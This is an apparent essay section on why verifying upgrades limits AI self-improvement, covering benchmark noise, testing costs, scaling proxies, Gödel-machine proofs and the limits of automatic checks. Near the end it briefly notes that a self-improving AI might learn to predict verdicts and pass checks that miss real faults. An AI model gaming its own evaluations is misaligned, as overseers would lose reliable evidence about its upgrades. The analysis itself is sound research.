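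Random variation can also look like progress, especially on small tests. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, audited reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. AIME 2024, a popular mathematics test in this area, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Retesting the same trained model with different random seeds gave standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on small tests. Changing the hardware moved some scores by up to 8 points.

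Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested nine models that others had made by applying reinforcement learning to a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. Two of the nine aimed for shorter answers rather than better ones. Of the other seven, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across the tests. The makers of three models called Open-RS had reported gains of 10 to 15%, but in the retest these models scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the original. Reinforcement learning did produce clear gains in models without earlier training in reasoning, and training on worked solutions from stronger models improved results more consistently.

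Small errors matter even when the measure is prediction error, which is much less noisy than a 30-problem test. In language models, prediction error *L* falls very slowly as training computation *C* grows, roughly as *L* ∝ *C*^(−α), with α as low as 0.05. It follows that

d*C*/*C* = −(1/α) × d*L*/*L*

Qiu and colleagues point out that a 2% difference in prediction error can look like a 40% difference in computation. A slightly unlucky baseline run is enough to produce a large apparent speed-up.

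Prediction error can also be the wrong thing to measure. In the audit by Zhao and colleagues, a change called Sigmoid Attention raised prediction error by 2.4% but lowered the average score on the twelve tests by 16 points. A developer who checked only prediction error might have accepted the change as nearly harmless.

Publication bias makes this worse. Suppose 40 teams each test a different useless change, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. About two teams will see an improvement. If those two publish and the other 38 don't, readers see two successes and no failures. Similar selective reporting can happen within a single project. Musgrave and colleagues found that most metric learning papers checked accuracy on the test data at intervals during training and reported the best figure.

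Finally, a change that improves models of one size may not improve models of another. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better methods had made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Most of the changes they tested improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and the improvement did not seem to depend on model size. Two changes helped more as computation grew. These were the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Together they accounted for 88% of the gain the team could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. That figure depends on a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters.

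If that is right, small tests can approve changes that fail at larger scales and reject changes that would work there. HybridNorm passed at 1.2 billion parameters and failed at 3 billion. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8 times to 29 times as Gundlach and colleagues required more accurate predictions. A change whose advantage started smaller but grew in the same way could look worthless in a small experiment.

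Gundlach and colleagues also found that gains overlap. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold saving. A candidate can therefore pass a fair test on its own and still add less than expected once other upgrades are in place. This lowers *g*, the gain from a successful candidate, without changing *p*.

### How much a passed test proves

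A good test can still produce many false successes if most candidate changes are useless. Suppose that 10% of candidates are real improvements, and that the test passes 80% of real improvements (its power) and 5% of useless changes (its false-positive rate). Out of 1,000 candidates, 80 of the 100 real improvements pass, along with 45 of the 900 useless changes, so 64% of the 125 apparent improvements are real. If the false-positive rate were 1%, only nine useless changes would pass, and about 90% of the apparent improvements would be real.

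This is an application of Bayes' theorem. If *w* is the power and *f* the false-positive rate, then

chance that a passed candidate is real = *p* × *w* / (*p* × *w* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The answer depends heavily on *p*, as the following figures for a test with 80% power show.

| Share of candidates that are real | Real share of passes, 5% false positives | Real share of passes, 1% false positives |
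|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 99% |
| 10% | 64% | 90% |
| 2% | 25% | 62% |

A loop that has used up its easy improvements moves down this table. The test that worked well at the start then lets through mostly useless changes, even though it is no less accurate than before. If AI systems become better at proposing changes, the loop moves up the table instead.

Demanding a higher score lowers the false-positive rate, but it also rejects more real improvements. With the same number of training runs and normally distributed noise, a pass mark strict enough to cut false positives from 5% to 1% would also cut the power from 80% to about 56%. Of the 1,000 candidates, 56 real improvements and nine useless changes would pass. A larger share of the passes would be real improvements, but the developer would reject 44 real improvements instead of 20. Keeping the power at 80% would require more training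 runs, each of which costs money.

More runs help only against noise. Retesting the 125 apparent improvements with fresh seeds would leave 64 real improvements and about two useless changes. But if a badly tuned baseline let 30% of useless changes pass, 270 of them would pass along with the 80 real improvements, and only 23% of the changes that passed would be real. Most of those 270 would pass again if the comparison were repeated with the same baseline.

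The calculation leaves out harm because it treats every failed candidate as having no effect. In the audit by Zhao and colleagues, five of the 19 changes made the model clearly worse, even after the strict correction. Large drops in performance like these are easy to catch if the developer measures the right thing. Small drops are harder to tell from noise, so some harmful changes will pass the check.

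### Whether published claims are a fair sample

The rough ideas that a company's researchers try each week probably fail more often than published methods, which their inventors at least thought worked. Zhao and colleagues chose changes that covered different parts of the Transformer, required published results for each on a model of at least half a billion parameters, and warned that the set was not a random sample.

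Other differences make the published record look worse than it should. The most successful changes become part of the standard design, so later audits no longer count them as candidates. SwiGLU and RMSNorm, for example, did well in the audit by Narang and colleagues and are part of the baseline in the later audit by Zhao and colleagues. Companies may also keep their best methods secret. A company usually develops and tests its ideas in its own code, which should help those ideas work if Narang and colleagues are right that improvements often depend on implementation details.

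Companies also have good reason to check more carefully than the average academic, who can publish a gain over a weak baseline. A company that adopts a false improvement bears the consequences in its next training run. Careful checking improves the quality of what companies adopt, but it doesn't raise the share of their ideas that work.

The published record is an even weaker guide to AI-written proposals. An AI can produce candidates far faster than people can, but *p* falls if it lowers its standards to do so. It could also screen its own ideas and put forward only the most promising, which would raise *p*. Some direct evidence exists. For example, the LM2LM study, discussed later, gives figures on how many AI-written proposals do harm.

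Final results from AI research systems can't show how often claimed improvements fail. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Qiushi Engine, an autonomous system that designed and ran experiments for BabyLM, a contest to train language models on very little text. Its score rose from 42.02 to 42.25 over two generations of models, and the best outside entry at the time had 41.80. The second generation used findings from the first, and two training runs with different seeds both beat ordinary further training, so one lucky run doesn't explain the gain. But these models, like published methods, were selected through a long search. Estimating *p* would require counting every change the system tried, including those it abandoned.

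## What a test costs and how much testing is worth paying for

A small improvement takes far more computing power to confirm than a large one, because a test has to separate the gain from random variation between training runs. Rare failures also take a lot of computing power to test for, since most tests will not trigger them. Developers can reduce the computing power needed in several ways, or they can decide not to test.

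### The price of confirming a small gain

Suppose that a developer trains *n* models with a change and *n* without it, and compares the average scores of the two groups. Let σ be the noise floor, which is the standard deviation between identical runs that differ only in their random seed. The difference between the two averages then has a standard deviation of σ√(2/*n*). If the developer ignores any difference smaller than 1.96 times that figure, a useless change will seem to help or harm only 5% of the time. For a true gain of δ to pass 80% of the time, it has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations above the pass mark. Solving for *n* gives the number of runs in each group:

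*n* ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²

In their audit of Transformer changes, Zhao and colleagues measured a noise floor of 0.208 percentage points. Each run of their 1.2-billion-parameter model took about 16 hours on eight accelerators (chips for AI work), or 128 accelerator-hours.

| True gain | Runs per group | Accelerator-hours for both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points (0.005) | 3 | 768 |
| 0.25 points (0.0025) | 11 | 2,816 |
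| 0.1 points (0.001) | 68 | 17,408 |

Halving the gain quadruples the compute needed to confirm it, because noise falls only with the square root of the number of runs averaged. The compute needed to confirm a given amount of total progress rises even faster, because there are also more gains to confirm. Two gains of 0.5 points take about 1,500 accelerator-hours to confirm, while ten gains of 0.1 points take about 174,000. This is the strongest support for the premise that checking takes more compute per unit of gain as a system improves. Larger models add to this because each run takes more compute. A run at 3 billion parameters took about three days on two machines, which is nine times as many accelerator-hours as a run of the smaller model if each machine had eight chips.

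These figures are rough because the noise floor was estimated from only three runs, though the quadrupling holds whatever the noise floor is. The true value could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate, so detecting a gain of 0.1 points might take as few as 18 runs per group or as many as 2,700. Zhao and colleagues also ran two of the modified designs three times each and found less variation, with standard deviations of 0.146 and 0.133 points. Pooling all nine runs would lower the number of runs needed per group from 68 to about 43.

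### Rare failures and long tasks

An average score can hide rare failures. If an upgraded agent deletes a customer's files once in every thousand tasks, its average barely changes. Suppose the agent fails with probability *q* on each task. The chance that it completes *n* independent tasks without failing is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* tasks with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting no complications from a new type of operation.

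An agent that has completed 300 tasks without failing could still fail once in a hundred tasks. Showing that it fails less than once in a thousand takes 3,000 tasks with no failures. That is 50 hours of work if each task takes a minute, but 24,000 hours, or nearly three years for a single copy, if each takes eight hours. Comparing the failure rates of two versions is harder than setting an upper limit on one. To have an 80% chance of noticing that an upgrade has doubled the failure rate from 1% to 2%, a developer needs about 2,300 tasks for each version.

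Aviation engineers have faced an extreme form of this problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered flight software that should fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. One copy of such a program would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure, and even with 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would be 114 years. Testing faster than real time can help when inputs arrive slowly in normal use. If a system receives one input a day but can process a test input in a tenth of a second, testing one copy would take about 16 months. Flight software receives ten inputs a second, which leaves almost no room for speeding up. An AI agent that answers letters could be tested on a year's worth in much less than a year, but an agent that trains new models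 would still have to wait for the training runs to finish.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates that if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, an observer with no prior opinion about it should give it only a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. The paper also describes the debugging of a command-and-control program, in which engineers fixed a fault after each failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the remaining ones take longer to find and matter less.

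Most AI upgrades don't need the reliability of flight software, and a failure rate of 1% is often acceptable. But in a self-improvement loop, each upgrade makes some of the earlier evidence out of date. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and the only way to rule this out seems to be a long run without failures. A company that replaces its agent every month never has more than a month of experience with any version, however many copies it runs. It can put a tight upper bound on the rate of failures that show up within a day, but not on the rate of those that take half a year to develop.

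### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

No company will train a full-size model 136 times to test one idea. The largest models take so much computing power that developers can train each only once, as König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) note in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*. Developers therefore test ideas on proxies, which are usually smaller models built in the same way. Smaller models take much less computation to train, because computation grows with the square of model size when the amount of training text grows in proportion. According to Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, training a model with a billion parameters takes as much computation as training 64 models with 134 million, or 1,024 with 34 million.

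To predict what will happen at full size, researchers fit a scaling law to the small runs. A common form is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

where *L* is prediction error, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the amount of training text. *E* is the error that would remain however large the model and its training data became. The researchers estimate *E*, *A*, *B* and the two exponents from small models and then put in the size of the large one. This can work very well. König and colleagues cite a 67-billion-parameter model whose developers accurately predicted its performance from runs that used a thousandth of the computation.

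Lourie and colleagues found that scaling laws can be reliable for models below about 100 million parameters if the models are tuned well. Many researchers had concluded otherwise, which the paper attributes to poor tuning. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, no usable law appeared. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are harder to tune because fewer combinations of settings work well for them. Even so, trying 256 combinations for both an old and a new design at 34 million parameters takes only half as much compute as training one model with a billion parameters.

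Tuning can also decide which of two candidates wins. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) estimates that how well researchers tune AdamW, the standard optimizer, can shift a rival's measured speed-up by 0.2x to 0.3x. That is most of the gap between the 1.4x and 1.1x speed-ups in the two optimizer studies discussed earlier, although real effects of model size are a likelier explanation, according to the paper. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that minor changes to the settings can reverse conclusions about which training data is better. A revised procedure, designed to find the data that would do best once the settings were tuned for it, gave results across 23 data recipes that agreed closely with those of fully tuned large models.

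Proxies are least reliable for predictions far beyond the sizes tested. Lourie and colleagues demonstrated this by revisiting the question of whether to rescale a Transformer's internal signals before or after each processing step. The field took nearly three years to settle on "before". Their small experiments used about as much compute as five runs at a billion parameters and favored the same answer at the sizes they tested. But when they let each design have its own value of *E*, the extrapolated curves crossed, predicting that "after" would do better at larger sizes. They still chose "before" because it was easier to tune and did better where they had data. However, they already knew the accepted answer, and a team working on an open question might have trusted the wrong curve.

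A model's useful skills are also harder to forecast than its prediction error. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie et al., 2025) cites earlier work in which as few as 39% of practical tasks improved predictably with scale. On some tasks, small models show no ability until they reach a certain size, and on others performance falls before it rises. The paper explains that a curve fitted to small models in such cases does not describe large ones, so no amount of small-scale data will fix the forecast. Prediction error can be a fairly good proxy for skills if the training text stays the same, but not if the text changes.

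Proxies can cut the cost of testing a change to a model's design or training method by a factor of hundreds, provided that the developer tunes them well and doesn't extrapolate too far. They help much less with upgrades meant to produce abilities that small models lack, which are the upgrades that matter most to a takeoff. König and colleagues add that experiments with small models cannot establish by themselves that their results carry over to larger models. Developers therefore have to run at least a few larger experiments as well.

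### Ways to make testing cheaper

A developer can test many changes in the same set of runs. Suppose there are ten candidates, and each of 136 runs includes a different, balanced selection of about half of them. Every candidate is then present in 68 runs and absent from 68, so the developer can use the same runs to measure a 0.1-point gain from each candidate. Testing the candidates separately would take 1,360 runs. Testing them together saves fewer runs if they interact, because the developer then also has to work out which combinations help.

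Bad candidates are often identifiable early in training. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) builds on successive halving, which gives every candidate a small amount of training, discards the worst half and repeats until one is left. The textbook *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives an example that starts with 81 candidates and keeps a third of them at each stage. If the stages give each survivor 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 units of computation, the total is 405 units, compared with 6,561 for training all 81 candidates fully.

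This kind of screening already works for changes that AI systems write. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), a language model wrote programs that decide which stored results another model should discard to save memory. Only about 12% of the programs passed the staged checks, and the researchers estimated that fully testing every program would have taken eight times as much computation. A first stage that uses even less computation is to have a language model predict the result, as Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) do in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, though the predictions need to be checked regularly against real runs.

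Early screening is best at catching large faults. HybridNorm, the change that failed at 3 billion parameters, broke down within the first 8% of its planned training. Li and colleagues point out that candidates with similar final results take longer to tell apart, so early screening will save less in a loop that has only small gains left. A test that stops early would also underrate some good candidates. Wen and colleagues found that the advantage of better optimizers grew with the amount of training data.

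Confirming a gain of 0.1 points would take three months on one eight-chip machine, or 16 hours on 136 of them running in parallel. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that improves programs whose results a computer can evaluate automatically. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), the agent runs these evaluations in parallel because evaluation often becomes the bottleneck.

A test also takes less computing relative to its benefit when many copies of a model use the result. For a company with 100,000 accelerators, 17,408 accelerator-hours is about ten minutes of its computing capacity, and every copy of the model would then have the improvement. Running many copies also reveals rare failures sooner. Butler and Finelli thought 10,000 copies of an aircraft system unrealistic, but a million copies of an AI agent would reduce their million-year wait to about 14 months. If the agents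 are doing useful work anyway, most of this evidence requires no extra test runs. However, all the copies share the same faults, so a problem that the tests missed can affect all of them at once.

AI can also write the tests. *CVEvolve* (2026) describes an agent that develops algorithms for processing scientific data and can write its own evaluation code while it searches. On data not used in the search, its best algorithm had an error of 0.12, compared with 0.23 and 0.50 for two systems with more rigid procedures. The freedom to write evaluation code was probably one of several reasons. But an AI that misunderstands a task may write a test with the same misunderstanding. Butler and Finelli describe a similar problem with human programmers. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed on the same inputs much more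 often than if their errors had been independent.

### When a test is worth buying

A test is worth buying only if it costs less than the loss it prevents, whether from adopting a bad upgrade or missing a good one. Suppose a candidate upgrade has a 30% chance of raising a company's output by 5% and a 70% chance of lowering it by 5%. Adopting it untested would change output by 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 5 = −2% on average, so a company that cannot test should reject it and gain nothing. With a perfect test, the company would adopt the candidate only if it worked, for an average gain of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5%, so no test of this candidate is worth more than 1.5% of output. A test that passes 80% of good candidates and 5% of bad ones is worth about 1%.

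If a candidate works with probability *p*, adds *g* when it works and does harm *h* when it doesn't, a test is worth at most the smaller of *p* × *g* and (1 − *p*) × *h*. A test is therefore worth little when the company is already nearly sure whether the candidate works.

The 1.5% applies for as long as the upgrade would stay in use. If that were a year, the test would be worth up to 18% of a month's output. If the next upgrade replaced this one after a month, the test would be worth up to 1.5% of a month's output. Faster upgrades therefore justify less testing of each one, unless the gain carries over into later systems, as a better training method would.

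This rule also sets a lower limit on the gains worth testing for. Halving a gain halves the value of the test and quadruples the computing it takes, so each unit of computing yields an eighth as much value. A company with eight times as many machines could justify testing for gains half as large, provided that each run still used the same amount of computing. Growth in computing power therefore lowers the limit, but slowly.

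Checking is optional, so it can't slow a developer more than skipping it would. A developer who finds no test worth running can still adopt or reject candidates based on whether they usually help. For candidates that either add or remove 5% of output, the table shows the most growth this developer could lose compared with one who has free, perfect tests.

| Chance that the candidate works | Average gain with no test | Average gain with a free, perfect test | Largest possible loss of growth |
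|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 1.5% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 2.5% | 100% |
| 70% | 2% | 3.5% | 43% |
| 90% | 4% | 4.5% | 11% |

This limit is reassuring only if most candidates work. If most of them fail, a developer who can't afford to test makes no progress, and the audits of Transformer changes suggest that many proposals are more likely to fail than to work. The limit also assumes that the developer has a good idea of the odds and the possible harm, and that no law or customer requires a test.

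Adopting a candidate and watching how it performs can replace a separate test with little loss of output. In the first example, suppose ordinary use would reveal a bad upgrade after a tenth of the period, and the company could then switch back. The average loss from bad upgrades would fall from 3.5% to 0.35%, and adopting the candidate without testing it first would add 1.15% on average. A separate test would be worth running only if it used less than 0.35% of output. Relying on ordinary use doesn't work for harm that it hides or that the company can't reverse.

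Older industries also went ahead when they could not test fully. Littlewood and Strigini quote guidance for certifying civil aircraft that set no numerical requirement for software failure rates, on the grounds that no available method could measure them with enough confidence. The authorities relied on good engineering practice and documentation instead. Under British nuclear guidelines, engineers were never to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so in practice they had to add separate safety mechanisms. Both industries kept using software, but they accepted less certainty or a more complicated design.

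### What competition does to the choice

A company with competitors can lose customers while it tests an upgrade. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of working, and would raise output by 5% if it works and lower it by 5% if it fails. Adopting it immediately adds 2% to output on average, while waiting for a perfect test raises the average gain to 3.5%. If the test takes a month, and a rival would use that month to win customers worth more than 1.5% of output, the company does better to skip the test. The pressure to skip it is weaker where customers quickly abandon a faulty product, because a failed upgrade then loses the company more than 5%.

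A company that is behind has another reason to gamble. If it needs a 5% improvement to win a contract and would otherwise get nothing, a gamble with a 30% chance of success is worth taking even if it loses 2% on average. The leader doesn't have this reason and can test more carefully, though a close race leaves it less time for checks.

Skipping tests does not necessarily slow the industry. If five companies each adopt a different untested upgrade with a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. The others can then copy it. The industry has in effect tested five upgrades in parallel, and the companies whose upgrades failed bear the losses. This works best when companies can see why a rival has improved faster. If they keep their methods secret, each has to repeat much of the same testing or take the same risk.

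## What proofs and automatic tests can guarantee

A proof can show that an upgrade will help before anyone runs it, while a test shows only how the upgrade did on a particular set of tasks. A computer can verify a finished proof quickly. But nobody could find a proof for most useful changes to an AI system, so a developer who insisted on proof would reject almost every upgrade. A developer who relied on tests would accept far more improvements, along with some mistakes.

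### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Utility is a measure of future success, such as the total reward the program will collect in the rest of its life. The machine works like this:

1. It starts with a program for its ordinary task and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has a list of axioms, or statements it takes as true, about its hardware, its code, its environment and its utility.
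2. The search program generates possible rewrites and tries to prove that switching to one of them now has higher expected utility than keeping the old code and continuing to search.
3. When it finds such a proof, a built-in routine confirms that the proof ends in a statement of the right form, and then runs the rewrite.
4. The rewritten machine carries on from there, perhaps with a better search program.

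If the machine keeps searching, it can still adopt any better rewrite it might find later. The proof takes this option into account, so it shows that waiting isn't worthwhile. Expected utility also includes the effects of all later rewrites, so any loss of the ability to make further improvements counts against a rewrite. This answers the regress that rwallace described.

Proofs can also save time. Schmidhuber points out that testing a lifelong strategy directly takes a lifetime, which leaves no time to test another. A proof could predict the result without running the test.

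### Why demanding proof blocks most upgrades

Some improvements are easy to prove. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to install, a machine can prove the rewrite is worthwhile without calculating the exact utility of either version.

Most AI upgrades are harder to reason about. Whether SwiGLU improves a language model depends on patterns in the training text, which nobody knows how to describe in axioms. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of a testing tool that may work well for a coding agent in one setup but confuse it in another.

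Finding a proof can also take far too long. Schmidhuber's search program tries short proof-writing programs before long ones. If the right program consists of 20 instructions, each chosen from ten possibilities, the search could take about 10²⁰ times as long as running that program alone. Even if the program ran in a microsecond, the search would take about three million years. A modern AI could shorten the search greatly by guessing proofs, but it would still need the missing axioms.

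Finally, Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so some real improvements may have no proof. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, people can't do much either. But people often make progress without proofs, as when SwiGLU became standard because models that used it scored better.

In the formula (*b* + *c*) / (*p* × *g*), demanding proof lowers *c*, the time to check a candidate. But it raises *b*, the time to build one, and lowers *p*, which now counts only working candidates that also have a proof. In the earlier example, where one candidate in ten worked, each 1% gain took 50 machine-days. Suppose building each candidate takes a day, looking for a proof takes another day, and checking the proof takes no time. If the developer can find proofs for 5% of the working candidates, each 1% gain takes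 400 machine-days. Proof is faster than testing only if the developer can find proofs for more than 40% of the working candidates.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with programming tests. Their system starts with a simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files, and produces one new version in each of 80 rounds. The underlying language model stays fixed.

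In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favoring those with high scores and few working offspring. A language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests a general improvement, which the parent writes into its own code. The new version then tries 10 tasks, and 50 more if it can still edit code. On the main benchmark, the most promising versions try 200 tasks in total. Every version that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

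The score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Only 51.3% of the new versions could still edit code, a basic function. Testing a version on 60 tasks cost about $350, which implies that testing the 41 or so working versions cost over $14,000, about two-thirds of the total.

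The archive made a large difference. The system reached 23% on SWE-bench when it kept only the latest working version, and 39.7% when it always modified the best-scoring one. Two of the changes that led to the best agent had lowered the score at first, so a check that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected them.

The experiment also gives some evidence that *p* can rise during self-improvement. When the original agent made all the changes, 32.5% of the new versions could still edit code, compared with 51.3% when improved agents made them. Each figure seems to come from a single run, though.

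A benchmark score guarantees much less than a proof of higher utility. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of tasks, while the original agent solved 19%. But the best Polyglot agent, which the system had developed using OpenAI's o3-mini, barely beat the original with two Claude models (33.3% against 32.0% and 36.8% against 35.6%), so the changes that passed the test mostly helped o3-mini.

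Later systems change different parts of the design. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) judges an agent by how well its descendants perform, because a good score doesn't guarantee good successors. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's creators proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate the original Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate the value from tests. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets the system edit its own procedure for proposing changes. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) improves the evaluator along with the agents, but checks each new evaluator against independent correct answers before using it.

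*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists scores of 56.7% and 78.3% for two later systems on a 60-task version of SWE-bench. These systems used different language models, so the scores don't show how much the new checking methods helped.

### A guarantee based on statistics

A developer can also limit the chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't help. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) does this by giving a system a lifetime error allowance, such as 5%. Each test uses up part of the allowance, so later tests have to be stricter. One schedule allows a 0.05 / [*k*(*k* + 1)] chance of error on the *k*th test, which is 2.5% for the first test and about 0.8% for the second.

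Wu and colleagues tried the method on a small numerical program with seven possible settings. The program solved 47.22% of its tasks when every change was rejected. A quick screening test raised this to 75.82%, but accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs. Adding the strict test removed those errors but used 8.9 times as many evaluations, and it raised the final score to 77.66%, so the quick test alone had achieved 94% of the gain.

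This kind of guarantee could cap self-improvement. Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of the evidence from each test has a fixed upper limit, the expected number of accepted upgrades is finite, because the tests eventually become too strict for even a perfect result to pass. A developer can avoid this by collecting more evidence for each test, and the amount needed grows slowly. By one of their formulas, the hundredth test needs about 2.2 times as much data as the first to detect the same gain, and the millionth about 4.6 times. The shrinking gains discussed earlier increase the data needed far more.

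The time a check takes also depends on what it certifies. In an image-recognition experiment by the same team, training took about four hours, while checking each of two candidates took about half a minute. The first candidate passed with a gain of 11.9 percentage points. The second had looked 0.4 points better during development but showed no gain on fresh test data, so it failed. Each check was quick because it covered only one finished model. Certifying the training method would have required training more models with different random seeds.

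### Why no automatic check is perfect

Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic check that always returns an answer can be both sound and complete for every possible program. Any such check will either accept some changes that don't help or reject some that do.

The proof imagines a perfect check, *V*, and derives a contradiction. Let the current program output 0, and count any program that outputs 1 as an improvement. Now write a candidate, *q*, that runs *V* on its own code and then makes the verdict wrong:

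- If *V* accepts *q*, then *q* outputs 0.
- If *V* rejects *q*, then *q* outputs 1.

If *V* accepts *q*, it has accepted a program no better than the current one, and if it rejects *q*, it has rejected an improvement, so *V* can't be perfect. *q* can run *V* on its own code because Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code.

A similar argument rules out a perfect search program, which only has to find one improvement in a list that contains at least one. Making the check random doesn't help, because a computer could work through all the possible coin flips and take the more likely verdict. Keeping the check secret makes *q* harder to write, but *q* still exists. The theorem doesn't apply to checks that rely on human judgment.

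It is easy to guarantee only soundness, by rejecting every change, or only completeness, by accepting every change. Accepting only changes with a valid proof is also sound and much more useful than rejecting everything, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many improvements.

### What time limits fix

Both guarantees become possible if the developer limits how long each candidate runs and how many candidates there are. The check can then try every candidate, so it will find one that raises the time-limited score if one exists, and will never accept one that doesn't. The trick with *q* no longer works, because a candidate that ran the whole check inside itself would run out of time before producing an answer.

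But Moser and colleagues describe a series of upgrades that each raise the time-limited score while lowering the true one. A program might start by solving ten tasks correctly but too slowly to count, which gives it a time-limited score of 0 and a true score of 10. The first upgrade solves one task quickly, solves eight slowly and fails one, so the time-limited score rises to 1 and the true score falls to 9. After five such upgrades, the program solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five, so both scores are 5.

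No candidate in this example tries to fool the check. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit. Running a test that takes ten times as long after every 20 ordinary tests would increase total testing time by 50%. Several harmful upgrades could still go into use between the longer tests, and later upgrades might build on them.

### How much imperfect checks slow progress

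The impossibility theorem shows that every automatic check misjudges some candidate upgrade, but such candidates may be rare. Even a check that misses infinitely many improvements can accept infinitely many others. If a check wrongly rejects 30% of good upgrades, and these are no better than the ones it accepts, each unit of progress takes about 43% longer. If the share of wrong rejections stays constant, the growth curve keeps its shape.

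The effect would be larger if the share of wrong rejections rose as AI systems improved. This could happen under a rule that required proof, if systems became harder to reason about as they grew. If the rule used tests instead, the AI proposing upgrades might learn to predict the verdicts. Moser and colleagues note that it could do so from past decisions or reviewers' comments. The developer might then need longer tests or more human review, both of which take time. So the theorem itself implies little about takeoff speed, but the situation it describes could become more common as AI improves.

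### Which checks are most reliable

In the ranking mentioned earlier, Chen and colleagues put formal verifiers first, which check every step of a proof. Execution comes second. A computer runs the candidate and either compares its output with a known answer or measures its performance, which is reliable for the cases covered. Learned judges come third. These are models trained or instructed to evaluate work, and they can make the same mistake repeatedly. Self-assessment comes last because a model that misunderstands a task is likely to misjudge its own answer too. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes make their answers worse when they try to correct them without outside information.

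The ranking describes how reliably a check applies its own standard, not whether that standard is the right one. A formal verifier can prove that a program meets its specification, but an expert may be a better judge of whether the program is useful.

Self-improvement seems to have gone furthest where checking is easy. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, counted 55 self-improvement loops in 22 fields. They placed each field on a five-step scale by how a benchmark of practical work in that field checks answers. All but two loops were in fields whose benchmarks use automatic tests, simulations or attempts to reproduce a published result. The exceptions were a loop in robotic manipulation, where the benchmark requires physical trials, and a narrow one in law, where it requires expert judgment. Fields with easier checks had more loops,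 even after the team adjusted for how much AI models knew about each field.

These figures show where researchers have built loops, not how much each loop improved. Researchers may also choose programming problems because they know programming best. Tan and colleagues found that models scored 35 to 83 percentage points lower on practical work than on tests of knowledge in the same areas. So the shortage of loops in fields such as law and history could be partly due to models' lack of practical ability.

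Mathematics is the clearest example of what a quick, reliable check makes possible. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before, so an AI can try thousands of approaches and safely discard the failures. AI systems now produce computer-checked proofs of research-level theorems. But Lean can't check whether a theorem's assumptions describe the real world. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* used Lean to check its theory of coding agents, and the check turned up a counterexample to one of its conjectures. The paper's conclusion about diminishing returns depends on the assumption that the quality of an agent's work has a fixed maximum, and Lean could not check that assumption.

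AI's success in mathematics supports the claim that AI advances quickly when results are easy to check, but it is weaker evidence about self-improvement. Proving a theorem doesn't by itself make an AI better at building its successor. For most changes to how a model learns, nobody can state a theorem whose proof would show that the change helps.

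## What happens when the best of many candidates is chosen

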